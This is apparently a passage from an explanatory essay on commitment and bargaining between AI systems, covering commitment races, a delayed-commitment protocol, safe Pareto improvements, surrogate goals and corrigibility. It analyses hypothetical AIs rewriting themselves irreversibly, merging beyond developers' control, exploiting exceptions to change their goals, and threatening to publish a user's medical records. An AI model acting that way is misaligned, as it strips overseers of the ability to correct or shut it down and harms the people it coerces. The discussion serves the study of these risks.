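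Suppose the person has 100 to spend over two years and cares equally about equal percentage changes in either year's spending. The need to spend in the first year, relative to the second, is equally likely to be any number from 0.5 to 1.5. With a need of 1, the person would plan to spend 50 in the first year. But once that year arrives, the second year counts for only 0.8 as much as planned, so the person would spend about 56. The best minimum saving here is about 44, which limits first-year spending to about 56. If the need is below 1, the person chooses freely and overspends a little. The rule's drawback is that a person with a need of 1.5, who had planned to spend 60, can spend only about 56.

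Similarly, the AI could promise Alice a minimum reward and decide later whether to pay more. Amador and colleagues also concluded that when the need can take only two values, the best arrangement never wastes money. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best contract can include a wasteful penalty. Such a penalty can separate people in real need from people who are only tempted, as the reversal cost of 8 does in the emergency example.

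### Why escape clauses can fail

An option to back out can also undermine a promise. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) considered a government that fixes its exchange rate but can devalue its currency if it accepts political damage. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to make up for it. Higher wages reduce employment, which gives the government more reason to devalue.

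In a simple version of his model, a government gains (1 + a)² by devaluing, where a is the devaluation that people expect. Suppose the political cost of devaluing is 3. If people expect no devaluation, the gain is 1 and the government keeps the exchange rate fixed. If they expect a devaluation of 1, the gain is 4 and the government devalues by that amount, so either expectation proves correct. Employment is the same in both cases, but the devaluation brings inflation, which doubles society's loss in this example. A political cost of 5 would prevent the bad outcome, but it would also stop the government from devaluing in some real emergencies.

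The same thing could happen to Alice's AI if her distrust made the promise less valuable to it. For instance, she might put less effort into a joint project because she expected the AI to leave, and so make leaving worthwhile.

Whether a broken commitment is forgiven depends largely on who judges the excuse. Lohmann argues that a commitment made by decree is credible when observers can punish its maker for breaking it. A large audience such as a country's voters can punish severely, but voters rarely have the time or knowledge to tell a good excuse from a bad one, as specialists can. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, often missed its annual monetary targets, but it explained why to an expert audience and its reputation didn't suffer. An AI that wants forgivable exceptions would similarly need observers who understand the situation it faced, and Alice would need to trust those observers.

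Lohmann also borrows *Sollbruchstelle*, a German engineering term for a part designed to break first to protect the rest of the machine. An AI with many promises could lock each one separately. It could then break a promise that had become disastrous without undoing the changes that hold it to the others.

Forethought suggests further safeguards for long-lasting agreements about a world with advanced AI. The parties could agree on a future AI model that can cancel the deal if it finds that they badly misjudged the terms, given what they could have known when they signed. That model would have to distinguish a mistake from bad luck, since the loser of a fair bet would also like to cancel it. A rule could also limit how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to 10% of their future resources.

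### Is it better to wait?

An agent that fears regret can put off committing. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, compared commitment to an irreversible investment. A government that doesn't bind itself this year can still do so next year, so waiting has a value that would be left out if the decision were treated as a one-time choice.

In Haubrich and Ritter's example, a government that had to make a permanent choice would adopt a fixed rule for monetary policy, whatever the state of the economy. If it could wait, it would do so about 30% of the time, when a large shock made the rule especially damaging that year. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. When the researchers raised the variance of the shocks by 10%, the government waited about 35% of the time.

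By this reasoning, an AI that doesn't yet understand its situation should be slow to make permanent promises. But some deals are possible only while the future is uncertain. In Forethought's example, two rival powers would both prefer an equal split, worth 5,000 units to each, to an even chance of winning outright, worth only 100. Once it is clear who would win, the likely winner has no reason to share.

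Waiting is also dangerous if a rival might commit first.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by the consequences of their actions. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves because they don't care who is to blame. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. This gives each agent a reason to commit before thinking carefully, even though all would do better if they all thought longer.

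An agent counts as committing first if it hasn't yet learned of a commitment by the other, even if the other committed earlier. If both agents commit this way, they may lock themselves into a disaster, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

Kokotajlo describes two AIs that rewrite themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of bullying, because they use different theories of fair division. One accepts the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other accepts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. When the AIs meet years later, they end up at war.

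The post gives no figures, but suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units and the first has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If the first AI follows the Nash solution and the second follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, the first considers any demand above 50 to be bullying, the second considers any offer below 67 to be an insult worth punishing, and both think they are only defending themselves.

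One objection is that people seldom get into such fights. Kokotajlo replied that an AI can commit itself by altering its code, whereas people find it hard to commit to lifelong revenge, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo was not certain the problem would be serious.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave a similar example in a research agenda published in April 2026. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Because each can verify the other's actions only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done so.

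Suppose the resource is worth 100. If one AI locks in a demand for 60, the other takes the remaining 40. If neither does, they split it evenly, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. Let p be the chance that the other AI has locked in its demand. Locking in is then worth 60(1 - p), and waiting is worth 50(1 - p) + 40p. Locking in is better if p is below 0.2. Two AIs that each put the chance at 10% will both lock in their demands and fight.

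Each AI could instead promise to demand 60 unless it finds that the other has made a conflicting commitment. This would protect both from a fight, but a rival that knows about the promise will make such a commitment. If the AI then backs down, the rival gets its 60. The rival might as well demand 90, since the AI would rather take 10 than nothing. The Center points out that an AI could foresee this exploitation and stick to its unconditional demand.

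### A commitment that comes back

A proposed protocol called Boomerang tries to break this deadlock by delaying the moment when commitments become binding. The AIs make their commitments through a shared system, which might be a blockchain or an international body. With a delay of one hour, it would work like this:

1. An AI publishes its commitment, and the system records the time. The commitment isn't binding for an hour.
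2. Before the hour is up, the AI decides whether to keep or cancel the commitment. It adds random data to its decision, so that nobody can guess it, and sends the system a hash of the result.
3. After the hour, the AI reveals the decision, and the system checks it against the hash.
4. An AI may make its decision depend on another AI's decision only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

Suppose A publishes a demand for 60 at 12:00, and B, which hasn't seen it yet, publishes the same demand at 12:01. By 12:30 both know that their demands conflict and that A was first. B can decide to cancel if A keeps its demand, but A's decision can't depend on B's. A keeps its demand, B's lapses, and they divide the resource 60 to 40 without a fight.

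A could try to frighten B during the hour by proving that it has already decided to stand firm. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An AI might get around this rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted go-between to submit it. It could also make its commitments outside the protocol, which therefore works only if nearly everyone prefers to use it.

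The AIs still race to be first, but a near-tie no longer has to end in disaster. But the protocol doesn't limit what the first AI can demand, and a second AI seeking a reputation for ruthlessness might still refuse to give way.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them do at least as well as before, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates the idea with two parties that would fight over a territory but could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as in the war. The parties don't have to agree about what is fair, and neither gives up bargaining power.

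*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which the second player has a third option, Concede, that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, because swerving is always better. But the players can sign a binding agreement that uses this option. Each privately writes down "Dare" or "Swerve", they reveal their choices, and they then do whatever the agreement prescribes.

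| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 |
| First Dares, second Swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First Swerves, second Dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "Dare" and the second writes "Swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "Dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of -2.

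Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons for daring or swerving as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume they will make the same choices. A player who expects to win still gets 5 and has no reason to refuse the agreement. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made such improvements substantially more common and larger.

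The agreement must bind the players firmly, since a player who has written "Dare" would rather not crash when the random draw requires it. The method therefore still depends on commitment, but uses it to make conflicts less harmful.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to computer programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default plan and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It follows its default unless the other program is also a renegotiation program. In that case, each program works out what the two defaults would do together. If both programs' rules give the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults.

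In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, for the second those values are reversed, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation programs, the assistants can still insist on those slots but fall back on the third if their demands conflict, so each principal gets 1.

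Either of the other slots would be better than that fallback for one principal and no worse for the other, but the fallback serves a purpose. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, that a player never loses by being willing to renegotiate down to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

The example in which both AIs demand 60 shows why. Suppose that when their demands clash, each gets only what it would have had by accepting the other's demand. Both get 40, and 20 goes unused. If B raises its demand to 70, A gets 30 but B still gets 40, so B gains nothing. If they shared the unused part equally, B would get 50 by demanding 60 and 40 + 15 = 55 by demanding 70, so it would demand more. A plain promise to back down would be even worse, because B would get the full 70.

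However, making clashes less damaging can also encourage recklessness. If a clash leaves each AI with 40, locking in 60 is worth 60(1 - p) + 40p, which is more than the 50(1 - p) + 40p from waiting whenever p is below 1. Both AIs then lock in and get 40, although they could have had 50 by waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects AIs to join schemes that soften clashes only with partners whose demands don't rise as a result, and it is still studying how an AI could prove this about itself. It also thinks that one of DiGiovanni and colleagues' algorithms needs repair, because offering the fallback unconditionally invites exploitation.

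An AI that has already locked its successor into demanding 60, with no way to renegotiate, can't use these methods. The Center wants to test whether current AI models recommend such hasty commitments, and to find out which early decisions by developers could rule out better commitments.

### Threats against something harmless

An AI can make a safe Pareto improvement by rewriting itself, or designing its successor, to have a surrogate goal. The surrogate goal is to prevent something harmless, such as anyone printing a certain meaningless number. The AI gives in to threats to print the number as often as it would to equally credible threats against the things it really values. A blackmailer then does slightly better by threatening to print the number, because printing it is easier than causing real harm. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, nobody loses anything important.

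The new dislike has to last, because if the AI could delete it as soon as somebody threatened to print the number, blackmailers would go back to threatening real harm. An AI that settled its demands before adopting the dislike, knowing that only a meaningless number would be at stake, might demand too much. The Center notes that surrogate goals may therefore work only if the AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

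Irreversible commitments can also conflict with human control. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without their approval. The Center describes a case in which a war between AIs has wiped out humanity, leaving nobody to approve a surrogate goal that could make the conflict less destructive. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. But the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, which would give a deceptive system an excuse to change its goals. Developers could avoid this by approving particular surrogate goals in advance.

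### Can people keep control of an AI that keeps its promises?

AI researchers call a system corrigible if the people responsible for it can correct it or shut it down. Suppose Alice's AI is corrigible and its developers own whatever it earns. The AI edits itself so that it can't change back, and Alice plays Nice. The developers can now retrain it. If retraining costs them 1 and the reward is worth 4 to them, they will do it. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, even though the AI can't undo its own edit. A corrigible system therefore can't make an irreversible commitment alone.

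Developers have good reasons to keep the power to shut down their models. A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 requires its models to accept shutdown. A model that follows the code can't guarantee on its own that it will still be working for Alice next year.

In 2019 Dai argued that this could put corrigible AIs at a disadvantage. He expected AIs to cooperate much more easily than people do, for example by merging. But an AI whose developers can shut down or alter its successors seems unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people. In the earlier merger example, each AI could make 40 alone and 50 with a joint successor. If there is a chance q that one side's developers will seize the successor and leave the other AI with nothing, the merger is worth 50(1 - q) to the other AI, which will refuse if q is above 0.2. Two AIs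 outside human control could merge and each make a quarter more, so competition might reward developers who give up control.

The argument is weaker if merging proves difficult. A neural network may have no separate set of goals to combine with another's, and an AI that can copy itself anywhere may escape its obligations more easily than a person can. In either case, giving up human control would bring a smaller advantage.

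Developers can also make the commitment jointly with the system. For example, they could put Alice's reward in an account that pays her if the AI shuts down before keeping its promise. They can then switch the AI off whenever it seems dangerous, but they can't take the 4 by doing so. If the AI has promised her a year of legal advice, they can deposit enough to hire a lawyer for the rest of the year.

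A promise not to alter the AI is harder to combine with safety. Suppose the developers agree not to retrain it for a year, and in the third month it starts leaking customers' data. They can switch it off, but they can't repair it. They could ask customers to approve the repair, but with thousands of customers, someone would have to decide for all of them. That person could also approve a bad change, so the parties have to weigh the risk of a broken promise against the risk of an AI that nobody can fix.

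Developers should weigh the risks of irreversible commitments differently for threats than for promises. In a 2025 report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, Hammond and colleagues warned that commitments can prevent recourse and make extortion easier. Suppose an AI threatens to publish Alice's medical records unless she pays. If its developers can stop it, she can appeal to them. If it has irreversibly bound itself to carry out the threat, they can't help her. Developers who agree to be bound by an AI's promises can refuse to be bound by its threats, and if Alice knows that, she has less reason to pay.
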